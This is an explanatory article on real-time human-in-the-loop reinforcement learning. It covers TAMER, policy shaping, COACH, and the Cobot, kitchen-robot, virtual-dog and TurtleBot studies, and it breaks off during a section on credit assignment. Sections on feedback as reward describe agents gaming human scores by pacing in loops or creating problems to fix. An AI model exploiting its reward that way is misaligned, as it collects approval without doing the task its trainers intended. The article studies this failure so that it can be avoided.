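# Real-time human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

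## What is real-time human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning?

Real-time human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer agent with input from a person who watches or works with it as it acts. The person's input changes the agent while training is still running. The agent may be a robot arm, a video game character or a language model that writes code. The person may score what it does, take over its controls or reply to it.

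Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number that indicates how good the result was, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that received high numbers. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the numbers before training starts. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good rule, or the rule gives a reward only at the end of a long attempt. A person watching the agent can then score its actions as it works. That person doesn't need to be good at the task. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which an agent trained on live scores became better at the task than the people who had scored it.

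Real-time human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning differs from related methods in that human input has to arrive while the agent is acting and change the agent before the session or deployment cycle ends. A session is a period in which the agent acts, a person responds and a learning program updates the agent. A deployment cycle is the time between two releases of a model that people already use.

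The phrase "human in the loop" is often used much more broadly. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that it applies to all reinforcement learning, because people design the agent, teach it, evaluate it and decide where to deploy it. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses the narrower term "real-time human-guided" for an observer who gives numerical scores while watching. The two conditions include takeovers and users' replies as well as scores, but exclude an engineer who writes a reward rule and has no further involvement.

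"Real time" covers a wide range of speeds. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a person scores every decision of the agent, and the agent learns continuously. At the slow end, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of the programmers who use it, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. For an earlier model, Tab, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. These loops are quick by industry standards, but a programmer who complains about an edit may go on working with the same model for hours, and Cursor trains the next version on that complaint together with billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from other people's work. Composer users therefore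 mostly cannot watch their own feedback take effect, as someone training a GUIDE agent can.

In offline preference learning, people compare pairs of recorded behaviours. A program uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that predicts the judgement a person would give, and the agent then trains against that model. People give no new input while the agent trains, so the method meets neither condition.

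### The basic concepts, in a small maze

Suppose a robot has to find a treasure in a maze. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 when it reaches the treasure, the same scoring GUIDE uses in one of its tasks. At one junction, the treasure is two steps away if the robot turns left and four steps away, around a loop, if it turns right.

The *state* is a complete description of the situation, here the robot's position and the layout of the maze. Often the agent has only a partial view of the state, called an *observation*. An *action* here is a move to the next cell. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "at the junction, turn left half the time". The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action.

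The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, or *episode*. From the junction it is −1 + 9 = 8 by the left and −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6 by the right, since the last step costs 1 and earns 10. Most methods also apply a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the left turn yields −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and the right turn yields about 3.85. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so both turns yield −1 and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

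Three further quantities build on the return, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening part of a tutorial, gives the standard definitions. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from the start. The *advantage* is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

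An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. At the junction, the left turn has a value of 7.1 and the right turn 3.85. If the robot turns left half the time, V is about 5.48, so the left turn has an advantage of +1.62 and the right turn −1.62. Once the robot turns left nine times in ten, V rises to 6.78 and the left turn's advantage drops to 0.32, even though the turn is as good as before. A trainer's scores follow the same pattern if the trainer stops praising a turn once the robot makes it reliably. Two well-known methods, TAMER and COACH, differ on whether a human score resembles a reward or an advantage.

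Data are *on-policy* when the policy now in training produced them, and *off-policy* when some other policy did. Runs from an hour ago, when the robot still turned right half the time, are off-policy for a robot that has since improved. So are any steps that a trainer drove. Some algorithms can learn from such steps all the same. The best achievable action value satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

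where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A record of one step supplies s, a, r and s′, and nothing in the equation depends on who chose a. Other algorithms need fresh data from the current policy. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for releasing Composer versions so often: old data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

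A *replay buffer* is a store of past steps from which the learner draws training batches, so one run through the maze can be used for many updates. This is useful when each step takes human attention or robot time. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the robot-training system HIL-SERL puts the steps of a takeover into two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for online experience. Stored scores can become outdated. Ji and Chen suggest that trainers tend to reward an agent for exploring early on and mark it down for the same behaviour later, and in recordings from GUIDE they found widely different scores for similar-looking behaviour. Their plots don't show whether the trainers changed their standards or were simply inattentive, but either would leave contradictory scores in the buffer.

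*Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts. A robot trained only on left turns has learned nothing about the loop on the right, and a wheel slip can put it there. Live input helps because it concerns the situations the agent is reaching now. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes a line of robot learning research in which people step in only when the robot gets into trouble or reaches unfamiliar states, and *BEE* (2026) adds that these takeovers supply corrective steps that a robot exploring alone would rarely find. This help is limited to the states the agent visits. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) note in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* that a trainer who only gives scores cannot score the states near the goal if the agent never gets near it.

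### One minute of a session

In GUIDE's treasure hunt, for example, 50 adults with no background in the algorithms or the tasks trained agents in ten-minute maze sessions. An episode lasts at most 15 seconds, so each minute allows at least four attempts. Ji and Chen, who reused the recordings, count ten scored moments in five seconds, or about 120 a minute.

1. The agent receives a picture of the part of the maze it has explored and outputs the point it will head for next. A simple path planner drives it there.
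2. The trainer watches on a screen. Say the agent turns back into a corridor it has already searched.
3. The trainer slides the mouse towards the low end of a rating window. The interface reads the position as a number between −1 and 1, say −0.6.
4. By then the agent has moved on, so the program has to work out which step the score refers to. This is *credit assignment*. GUIDE assumes a constant delay and attaches the score to the step that far back.
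5. The learner adds the score to the maze's own reward, so that the turn earns −1.6 where it would have earned −1. A standard algorithm then adjusts the parameters of the agent's neural networks.
6. In later attempts the agent becomes a little less likely to turn back. The trainer sees the new behaviour and scores that.

The adjustment in the fifth step is easier to follow in the simpler system of Li and colleagues, where a person scores an agent in a grid of 30 cells. Their learner fits a reward model, a weighted sum of features of the state and action, with weights w and features φ. When a score arrives, a probability curve for human reaction times divides it among the last few steps, and each of those steps receives its share as a label h. The update is

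w ← w + α (h − w·φ) φ

where α is the learning rate. Take invented numbers: the trainer gives −1, the curve assigns 70 per cent of it to the wrong turn, the model had predicted +0.2 for that turn, a single feature with value 1 describes it, and α is 0.1. The label is −0.7, the error is −0.9, and the prediction falls from 0.20 to 0.11. The model still expects mild approval for a bad move after one clear rebuke, and the trainer has to repeat the rebuke twice before the sign changes.

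In GUIDE, a person gives scores for ten minutes, then a model that has learned to imitate those scores takes over for another ten. Only the first ten minutes involve real-time human input as defined above.

### The channels of input

People can put information into the loop in several ways, and Retzlaff and colleagues also list advice about actions and full demonstrations. Most of the research on live input concerns these channels:

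| Channel | What it tells the agent | What it demands of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback: a score such as +1, −1 or a point on a slider | How good the recent behaviour was, but not what would have been better | Steady attention and sound judgement; no skill at the task itself |
| Intervention: the trainer takes over the controls during an episode | What to do in this state, and that the agent's own course looked bad to the trainer | Enough skill to do the task, a control device, and a quick reaction |
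| Users' replies and edits: a complaint, a follow-up request, a change to the agent's work | Whether the result served the user, often for a whole piece of work at once | Nothing beyond ordinary use |

A takeover gives more information per second than a score because it shows the better action, but it requires more effort from the person. Replies and edits require no extra effort from the user, but the developer has to turn them into numbers. Cursor, for instance, tracks whether the model's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. A user may delete good code for reasons unrelated to the model, so learning from this signal takes far more data than learning from a trainer's deliberate scores.

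### Early experiments: a chat room and a kitchen

Cobot, a program in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, was one of the first agents to learn from live human reward. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues described it in *Cobot* (2001). It operated in the busiest public room and every few minutes chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two people or starting a "roll call", a local word game. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted ordinary social gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker signals, so people in the room trained it both deliberately and simply by reacting to it. It kept a separate policy for each member and blended the policies of those in the room, which stopped the most active members from dominating.

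Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, so at most about one action in twenty drew a response. Most people responded rarely: 218 did so 20 times or fewer, while one person responded 594 times. Two of the nine actions were roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose a roll call for that person with probability 0.99, up from two in nine at the start, which matched the rewards the person had given.

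Yet the average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that tastes change, so a joke that amused people in May may annoy them by August. The other is that people stopped responding once they had what they wanted. Two of the most dedicated trainers gave less and less feedback even as Cobot's behaviour came to fit their preferences. The second explanation has better evidence, though it comes from only two people. If it is right, the average reward can fall while a program is learning successfully, and it is a mistake to treat silence from the most satisfied trainers as indifference.

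In conventional reinforcement learning, a reward refers to something that has already happened, but Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also use rewards to guide what the learner does next. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) describe 18 people who taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by sending rewards between −1 and 1, either in general or by clicking on a particular object. The instructions said that these messages were feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood in front of it. That situation is not part of any correct sequence, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick up the object. The learning algorithm could not treat the reward as a hint, so it applied it to Sophie's previous action. Thomaz and Breazeal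 then gave the robot a way to receive guidance, and a second study showed significant improvements on several measures of learning.

In the kitchen study, feedback rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to tail off as it had with Cobot in the chat room. Participants said in interviews that they gave more rewards once they realised that the rewards were working. The settings differ enough to explain some of the contrast. Sophie's trainers sat through one session and earned between 5 and 10 dollars depending on how well she baked, while Cobot's came and went for months with no task to finish. Rewards made up 69.8 per cent of Sophie's feedback, and most participants gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter, before she was doing much right. When one of the grid-world researchers trained a similar score-based agent, between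 75 and 82 per cent of the feedback was negative. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different and that trainer knew the algorithm, but it suggests that the balance of praise and blame depends on the trainer as well as on the agent's performance.

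## Is human feedback a reward or a comment on behaviour?

Before an agent can learn from a trainer's "+1", its designer has to decide what the number means. It could be a reward for the agent to collect, a grade for the last action, a vote that the action was correct, or a sign that the agent did better than usual. Each interpretation has its own update rule, so the same scores from the same person can produce different agents.

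### Feedback as a reward to accumulate

The oldest approach puts the trainer's score where the programmer's reward would normally go. Cobot learned this way. So did Sophie, the kitchen robot, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe as a Q-learning agent that maximised the sum of the person's rewards and the kitchen's own. Q-learning keeps a table of action values and corrects one entry after each step:

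Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here h is the score and α is the learning rate. The term with γ adds what the agent can still earn from the next state, so a score raises the value of every action that leads towards it. The agent can therefore learn the whole route from a single "+1" at the treasure, given enough attempts.

The same term can also teach the agent never to arrive. Suppose the robot stands in a corridor, two steps from the treasure, and the episode ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the treasure and 0 for each step back, and the discount is 0.9. Walking straight to the treasure earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Stepping forward, back and forward again for ever earns

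1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

An agent that maximises its return will pace up and down, even though the trainer never praised a wrong move. Researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*. The problem gets worse as the agent gives future rewards more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop earns about 50, while finishing earns 1.99. Finishing earns more only when the discount factor is below about 0.62.

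Scoring each step back at −1 removes the incentive to loop, because the praise for the step forward and the penalty for the step back nearly cancel. The loop then earns (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, the average score for a step back has to be below about −0.71 to remove the incentive. A trainer who always praises forward steps but scolds only seven in ten backward steps would still make looping slightly more rewarding.

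Such loops occur in practice. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites two earlier works for the finding that treating feedback as reward often leads to positive reward cycles. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues ran into infinite loops in *Policy Shaping* when they added a simulated trainer's feedback to the reward in two small video games. In Frogger, where the player crosses a road, they had to limit the feedback to 1 point to avoid the loops, while in Pac-Man they could use 100. The Pac-Man agent also moved back and forth between neighbouring cells, but only until an approaching ghost drove it away.

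Another objection is that if the agent adds up the trainer's scores, the trainer has to keep track of the totals, which few people could do while watching a game. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) points out that if only the final result matters, every route to that result must receive the same total. An action that creates a problem must lose the agent more points than it can regain through the sensible actions that limit the damage. Otherwise the agent can raise its total by creating problems and then fixing them.

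Treating feedback as reward can still work. MacGlashan and colleagues mention its use in controlling a prosthetic arm and in Cobot's chat room. GUIDE's treasure hunt also treats scores as reward, and it happens to be safe from positive cycles because a score can at most cancel the penalty for a step, so the agent can't gain net reward by walking in circles.

### TAMER: predict the score and take the best action now

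Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), removes the sum over future scores. The agent learns a model Ĥ(s, a) of the score the trainer would give for action a in state s, and in each state it takes the action with the highest predicted score:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

At each step, the program collects any feedback the trainer has given since the last step. If there is some, it adjusts the model with the same kind of weight update as the grid-world learner described earlier. Otherwise it skips the update, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied. Either way, it then reads the new state and picks the action with the best prediction.

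TAMER does not look ahead, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already looked ahead. Someone who sees the robot turn into a dead end gives the turn a low score immediately, even though the consequences come later. The score therefore labels the action directly, and learning from it becomes an ordinary prediction problem. In the corridor, one step from the treasure, the model predicts +1 for going forward and 0 for going back, so the agent goes forward and the episode ends.

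The model only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, so its predicted scores need not be accurate. This matters because people give few scores, and a model that learns in small steps may never reach the true values. TAMER also needs no random exploration as long as the trainer knows which actions are bad. Repeated punishment lowers the predicted score for a bad action until another action has a higher one, and the agent tries that instead. However, the trainer has to supply all the foresight. If the trainer scores only the arrival at the treasure, TAMER cannot pass that score back to the earlier moves along the corridor.

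Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine trainers in Tetris and nineteen in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone ran reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best published methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. For the first five episodes of Mountain Car, the trained agents did better than a standard algorithm tuned for 20 episodes. After that, the two were comparable. These results support TAMER as a way to learn quickly from very little experience, and show that short-sighted choices can be good enough when a person supplies the judgement.

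MacGlashan and colleagues observe that, because the agent maximises only the immediate score, TAMER's scores effectively stand for Q\*, the value of an action to an agent that behaves perfectly afterwards. That value does not depend on how well the agent behaves now, so a trainer who fits the method would give the same action the same score throughout training. Knox and Stone guessed instead that people expect more as the agent improves. They called the trainer's standard a "moving target" and therefore chose a learner that could follow gradual changes. They had not tested the guess, and their Tetris sessions provided little evidence about it, since most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game.

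### Policy shaping: count the labels as evidence

Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a program should read "right" and "wrong" as noisy evidence about which action is correct. Suppose a trainer's label is correct with probability C, each label is independent of the others, and the action is as likely to be right as wrong before any labels arrive. If D is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, then Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right:

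C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

For a trainer who is correct 80 per cent of the time and has given two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, C = 0.8 and D = 2. The probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. One more "right" label raises it to about 0.98, and two "wrong" labels after that lower it to 0.8. The probability depends only on the difference, so five "right" and three "wrong" labels give the same 0.94 as two "right" ones alone. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing and the result is 0.5 whatever the labels.

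The agent in this method also learns from the task's own reward, and it uses that experience to estimate the probability that each action is best. It multiplies each estimate by the probability from the labels, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose that at the maze junction, the robot's own experience gives the right turn a probability of 60% and the left turn 40%, while the trainer has labelled the left turn correct twice and has not labelled the right turn.

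The outcome then depends on how many actions are assumed to be correct. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind, so praise for the left turn counts against the right turn. The robot goes left about 91 per cent of the time. Cederborg and colleagues use a version that judges each action separately and leaves the unlabelled turn at 0.5, and their robot would go left only about 56 per cent of the time. Assuming a single best action gets much more information from each label, but the assumption is wrong wherever two routes are equally good.

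Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated trainer, which let them set how often feedback came and how often it was correct. They scored performance on a scale where 0 matches an agent that learns without feedback and 1 is the most that agent could have gained. With a correct label after every action, their algorithm, Advise, scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward gave scores of 0.54 and 0.11. With feedback on half the actions and 80 per cent of it correct, Advise still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). Advise therefore had a clear advantage with perfect labels, but not always with imperfect ones, which are what people give.

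Advise has one setting for the trainer's input, the estimate of C, which doesn't depend on the size of the task. The competing methods needed several settings, which the experimenters had to tune for each game. A low estimate is fairly harmless, since at 0.55 the agent learned about as fast as one without feedback. A high estimate sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can leave the agent with a poor policy when feedback is rare.

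A NeurIPS referee objected that counting labels still turns them into values, contrary to the paper's claim. D is a number, but it differs from a reward in practice because the program never adds it up over future steps, so an agent cannot collect more of it by walking in circles. The referee also found the name "policy shaping" misleading, since people label single actions rather than whole policies.

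Cederborg and colleagues then tried the method with 26 human volunteers. They set C to 0.7 and compared the volunteers' labels with those of a simulated trainer that knew one winning strategy for Pac-Man. The volunteers were silent about 30 per cent of the time, yet their labels led to better agents, which the study measured by the average expected score over 1,000 games of learning:

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
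|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers with open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They attribute the result to the simulated trainer marking every departure from its own strategy as wrong, including moves that would have won by another route, whereas people can approve of several good moves. The result is encouraging for the use of human labellers, but the volunteers judged recorded games rather than live play, and the agent received all the labels before it began to learn. The volunteers never saw it improve, so they had no reason to change their standards in response.

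### COACH: compare the action with the agent's usual behaviour

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that the right score for an action stays the same while the agent learns. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people give *policy-dependent feedback*, in which the score for the same action depends on how well the agent has been doing. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage.

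COACH is an adaptation of a standard family of algorithms, the actor-critic methods. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* is a learned estimate of state values, and after each step it supplies a number for how much better or worse things went than expected. On average that number equals the advantage. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's score f in its place:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

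Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent trying some actions more often than others.

In the maze junction example, suppose a single parameter sets the probability of turning left and the learning rate is 1. If the robot turns left half the time, a "+1" for a left turn raises the probability from 50 to 62 per cent, a "−1" lowers it to 38, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. If the robot already turns left 90 per cent of the time, a "+1" raises the probability only to 91. A positive score always makes the action more likely and a negative score always makes it less likely, whatever scores the trainer gave before.

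MacGlashan and colleagues name three habits of animal trainers that this interpretation allows for. In *diminishing returns*, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. The advantage shrinks in the same way, as it did for the left turn in the maze. In *differential feedback*, the trainer gives larger scores for larger improvements. The third habit is to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later. They also call this "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to Griffith's method.

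An action's advantage can change sign as the agent learns. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8 points. When the agent nearly always takes the worst action, its average is about 2, so the middle action has an advantage of about +3. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, its average is about 8, and the middle action has an advantage of about −3, even though it is still worth 5 points.

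COACH converges to a local optimum if the trainer's scores equal the advantage on average. The trainer would have to know the agent's policy to give exactly such scores. People estimate the policy by watching the agent, and their estimate may be out of date or wrong.

### The virtual dog experiment

People give less feedback as an agent improves, as Cobot's most dedicated trainers did. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this could be policy-dependent feedback or fatigue. They therefore looked for a change in the sign of the score for an identical action, which fatigue could not easily explain.

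The experimenters recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. The experimenters told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples of all three. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

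Each participant watched three walks. The first two were bad, alright or good, depending on the group. The third was always the alright walk, so all groups ended up scoring the same first step:

| First two walks | Mean score for the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

As MacGlashan and colleagues had predicted, people tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to punish it otherwise. The scores after bad walks differed significantly from those in the other two groups. A reward model that assigns one fixed score to this step would be wrong for at least one group.

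The results fit the advantage less well in detail. For a dog that always takes the alright route, the first step of that route is average behaviour, so its advantage is zero, but participants gave it −18.3. After two good walks, the same step is a clear decline and should have received the harshest scores, but the mean was −10.8, and the difference between the alright and good groups was not significant. The scores look more as if participants judged the detour poor by a fixed standard and gave credit to a dog that had just stopped walking through the green. They may also have lost patience with a dog that made the same detour a third time. The experiment gives good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but only weak evidence that the advantage is the right formula for it.

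The setting was also artificial. The dog followed a script and learned nothing from its trainers, the comparison rests on a single step, and the instructions drew attention to the dog's skill. The published account omits the number of participants. Scores varied widely within each group, so an individual trainer may behave quite differently from the average.

The negative scores for the dog whose performance stayed "alright" suggest that trainers reward both improvement and absolute performance. The later review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) goes further than these data when it concludes from the study that trainers tend to reward improvement rather than absolute performance.

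### The TurtleBot study

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to go forward, go backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer gave scores of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller and could not see the image features on which the robot based its choices. Because no one can score thirty decisions a second individually, the program shifted each score back by about 0.2 seconds and spread it over earlier steps.

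The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result:

- It approached a pink ball when the ball was far away and backed off when it was near.
- It hid from the ball, by backing away when it was near and turning away when it was far.
- It followed the ball.
- It went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach each object and then turn away, one object at a time, and the robot combined the two when both were present.
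- It drove to the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball as a lure to lead it to the cylinder and gave a +4 that reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards it went there without the ball.

With TAMER, the same robot learned the first three behaviours but failed at the last two. It tended to forget an earlier lesson when the trainer taught it a new one, so the trainer had to repeat the feedback. Knox and Stone had reported that TAMER did not unlearn in Tetris, unlike several competing methods, though they based this mainly on training done by one of them.

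MacGlashan and colleagues used a simple case to show how the forgetting could happen. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving a rapid burst of rewards, which the program added into one large score, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded this with a single "+1", it drove forward.

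The update rule explains the failure. In an invented example, TAMER's model predicts a score of 5 for staying and 3.5 for moving forward, and each new score moves the prediction halfway to that score. If the trainer gives "+1" as praise for staying, the prediction for staying drops from 5 to 3, below the 3.5 for moving forward. Under COACH, the same "+1" would have made staying more likely.

This is a weakness in TAMER for trainers who vary the strength of their praise or reduce it over time, but it is unknown how often ordinary people would train this way. The only trainer in the study was one of the co-authors, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns, which COACH accommodates and TAMER does not. MacGlashan and colleagues call the results qualitative and report no success rates. They also designed the image features by hand around the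 ball and the cylinder. The comparison on the lure task was also uneven, because COACH had a +4 button that reinforced a long stretch of past behaviour and TAMER had no equivalent. The study showed that a skilled trainer can teach a real robot quickly with COACH, but not whether a novice could, or whether COACH would beat TAMER with a novice trainer.

### Matching the interpretation to the trainer

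No update rule suits every trainer. The table works out from the rules what each would do with three plausible habits:

| Trainer's habit | Feedback as reward | TAMER | Policy shaping | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives smaller and smaller praise for a good action | The action's value falls | The predicted score falls, and another action may overtake it | Each "right" still counts in full | The action becomes more likely, in smaller steps |
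| Praises a mediocre action at first and punishes it later | The value falls gradually | The predicted score falls gradually | One "wrong" is needed to cancel each earlier "right" | Each punishment makes the action less likely, though slowly if the agent was almost certain of it |
| Scores only the final success | The score spreads back to earlier steps over many attempts | Only the last step benefits | Only the last step benefits, and the agent learns the rest from the task's reward | Only the steps over which the program spreads the score benefit |

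The last habit gives the best reason to treat feedback as reward. A person who cannot judge the intermediate steps can still recognise success, and the agent then has to learn which steps led to it. TAMER and COACH, by contrast, rely on a person who can tell good steps from bad ones as they happen.

Zhang and colleagues report that MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the methods on synthetic feedback, and that each one's convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind it was designed for. They add that the kind of feedback people give may vary with the task and the trainer. Instructions can change it too. The designer can therefore either adapt the program to the trainer or tell the trainer what the program will do with a score. Telling the trainer takes less work, but Sophie's trainers used rewards as hints even though their instructions described rewards as feedback.

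Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose. Their agent has four ways to use the same human signal h, each with a weight B:

- *Reward shaping* adds B·h to the task's reward.
- *Value augmentation* adds B·h to the agent's estimate of an action's long-term value.
- *Action biasing* adds B·h only when the agent compares actions, and leaves its learned values alone.
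- *Control sharing* follows the person's preferred action some of the time and the agent's own policy the rest of the time.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of these methods at random, favouring those that have led to high returns so far. It then updates its estimate for that method, and for the others to the extent that they would have chosen the same actions. Yu and colleagues report that this worked in Pac-Man and in a pole-balancing task, with both simulated and human trainers. The approach needs a task reward to judge the methods by, so it cannot show whether the agent has misunderstood the trainer's scores when those scores are the only measure of success.

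## How is late or missing feedback matched to the right action?

A person who gives feedback by pressing a button while watching an agent always responds slightly late. MacGlashan and colleagues report a typical delay of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event the feedback refers to. Their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken another 6 to 24 actions by the time feedback arrived. Matching feedback to the right action therefore gets harder as the agent acts faster.

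### Spreading a score over recent actions

TAMER treats the trainer's delay as random. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, one of the modules in a TAMER agent is a "credit assigner", which uses a probability curve f for the delay. If a score arrives at time T, the credit for an earlier action is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = T − end to x = T − start

where "start" and "end" are the times at which that action began and finished. The credit is the probability that the score refers to that action. In a review of the field, Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, note that the best curve is still largely unexplored. Researchers often use a uniform one, in which every delay between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely.

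If an agent acts every 100 milliseconds and the window covers 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before a score, a score that arrives one second into the session is split among the six actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Each gets one sixth of the credit (0.1 / 0.6). The two most recent actions get none, because the trainer has not had time to react to them. At the TurtleBot's action rate, the same window covers about 18 actions.

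If the trainer meant only one of the six actions in the window, most of the credit goes to the wrong actions. The agent can still learn, because these errors tend to average out over many scores. If the trainer keeps praising a left turn, the turn is in the window every time, while the actions around it vary. Fast agents also often repeat an action for many steps, so the window may contain mostly that action. But if two actions always occur together, the agent cannot tell from the scores which one earned the praise.

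The credits can enter the update in different ways. Suppose the model predicts a score of 0 for all six actions, and the trainer gives a single "+1":

- The original TAMER compares the score with the credit-weighted average of the six predictions, and raises them until that average reaches 1.
- A later version, "aggregate" TAMER, gives each action its share of the score as a label, so each prediction moves towards one sixth. Shares from several quick presses add up.
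- Deep TAMER, which Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, built to learn from game images with a neural network, gives each action the full "+1" as its target but only a sixth of the usual weight in the update.

MacGlashan and colleagues used the aggregate version in the TurtleBot test where a single "+1" undid earlier praise. Warnell and colleagues suggest that their version better reflects the idea that a score applies to individual actions. They changed the network and the update together, so their experiments don't show how much the new update contributed.

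### Waiting for the pins to fall

Reaction time is only part of the delay, because people may wait to see what an action leads to. Warnell and colleagues had people train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling at about 20 actions per second. The trainers tended to wait to see how many pins had fallen, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the relevant throw or spin.

The experimenters compared a uniform delay curve from 0.28 to 4 seconds with a gamma distribution from earlier TAMER work. The gamma curve peaks at about 0.28 seconds and then tails off. The nine people who trained with the uniform curve produced better agents than the eight who trained with the gamma curve.

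The reason is that the uniform curve's formula puts about 54 per cent of its credit on actions from 2 to 4 seconds ago, while the gamma curve's formula puts less than 1 per cent there. With the gamma curve, nearly all the praise for a good throw went to what the agent did after throwing the ball. The groups were small, but the difference in credit is large enough to make the result believable.

The drawback of a wide window is that it spreads credit over about 74 actions, so the throw itself gets little more than 1 per cent. Deep TAMER compensates with a replay buffer that stores every score with the actions in its window. Trainers gave roughly 1,000 scores in 15 minutes, or about one every 25 steps, while the program ran an extra update from the stored scores every 10 steps.

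### Shifting the score back by a fixed delay

COACH attaches a score to the action a fixed number of steps earlier. On the TurtleBot the delay was six steps, or 0.198 seconds, which is at the fast end of human reactions. To reach earlier actions as well, COACH uses an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that fades with every step:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

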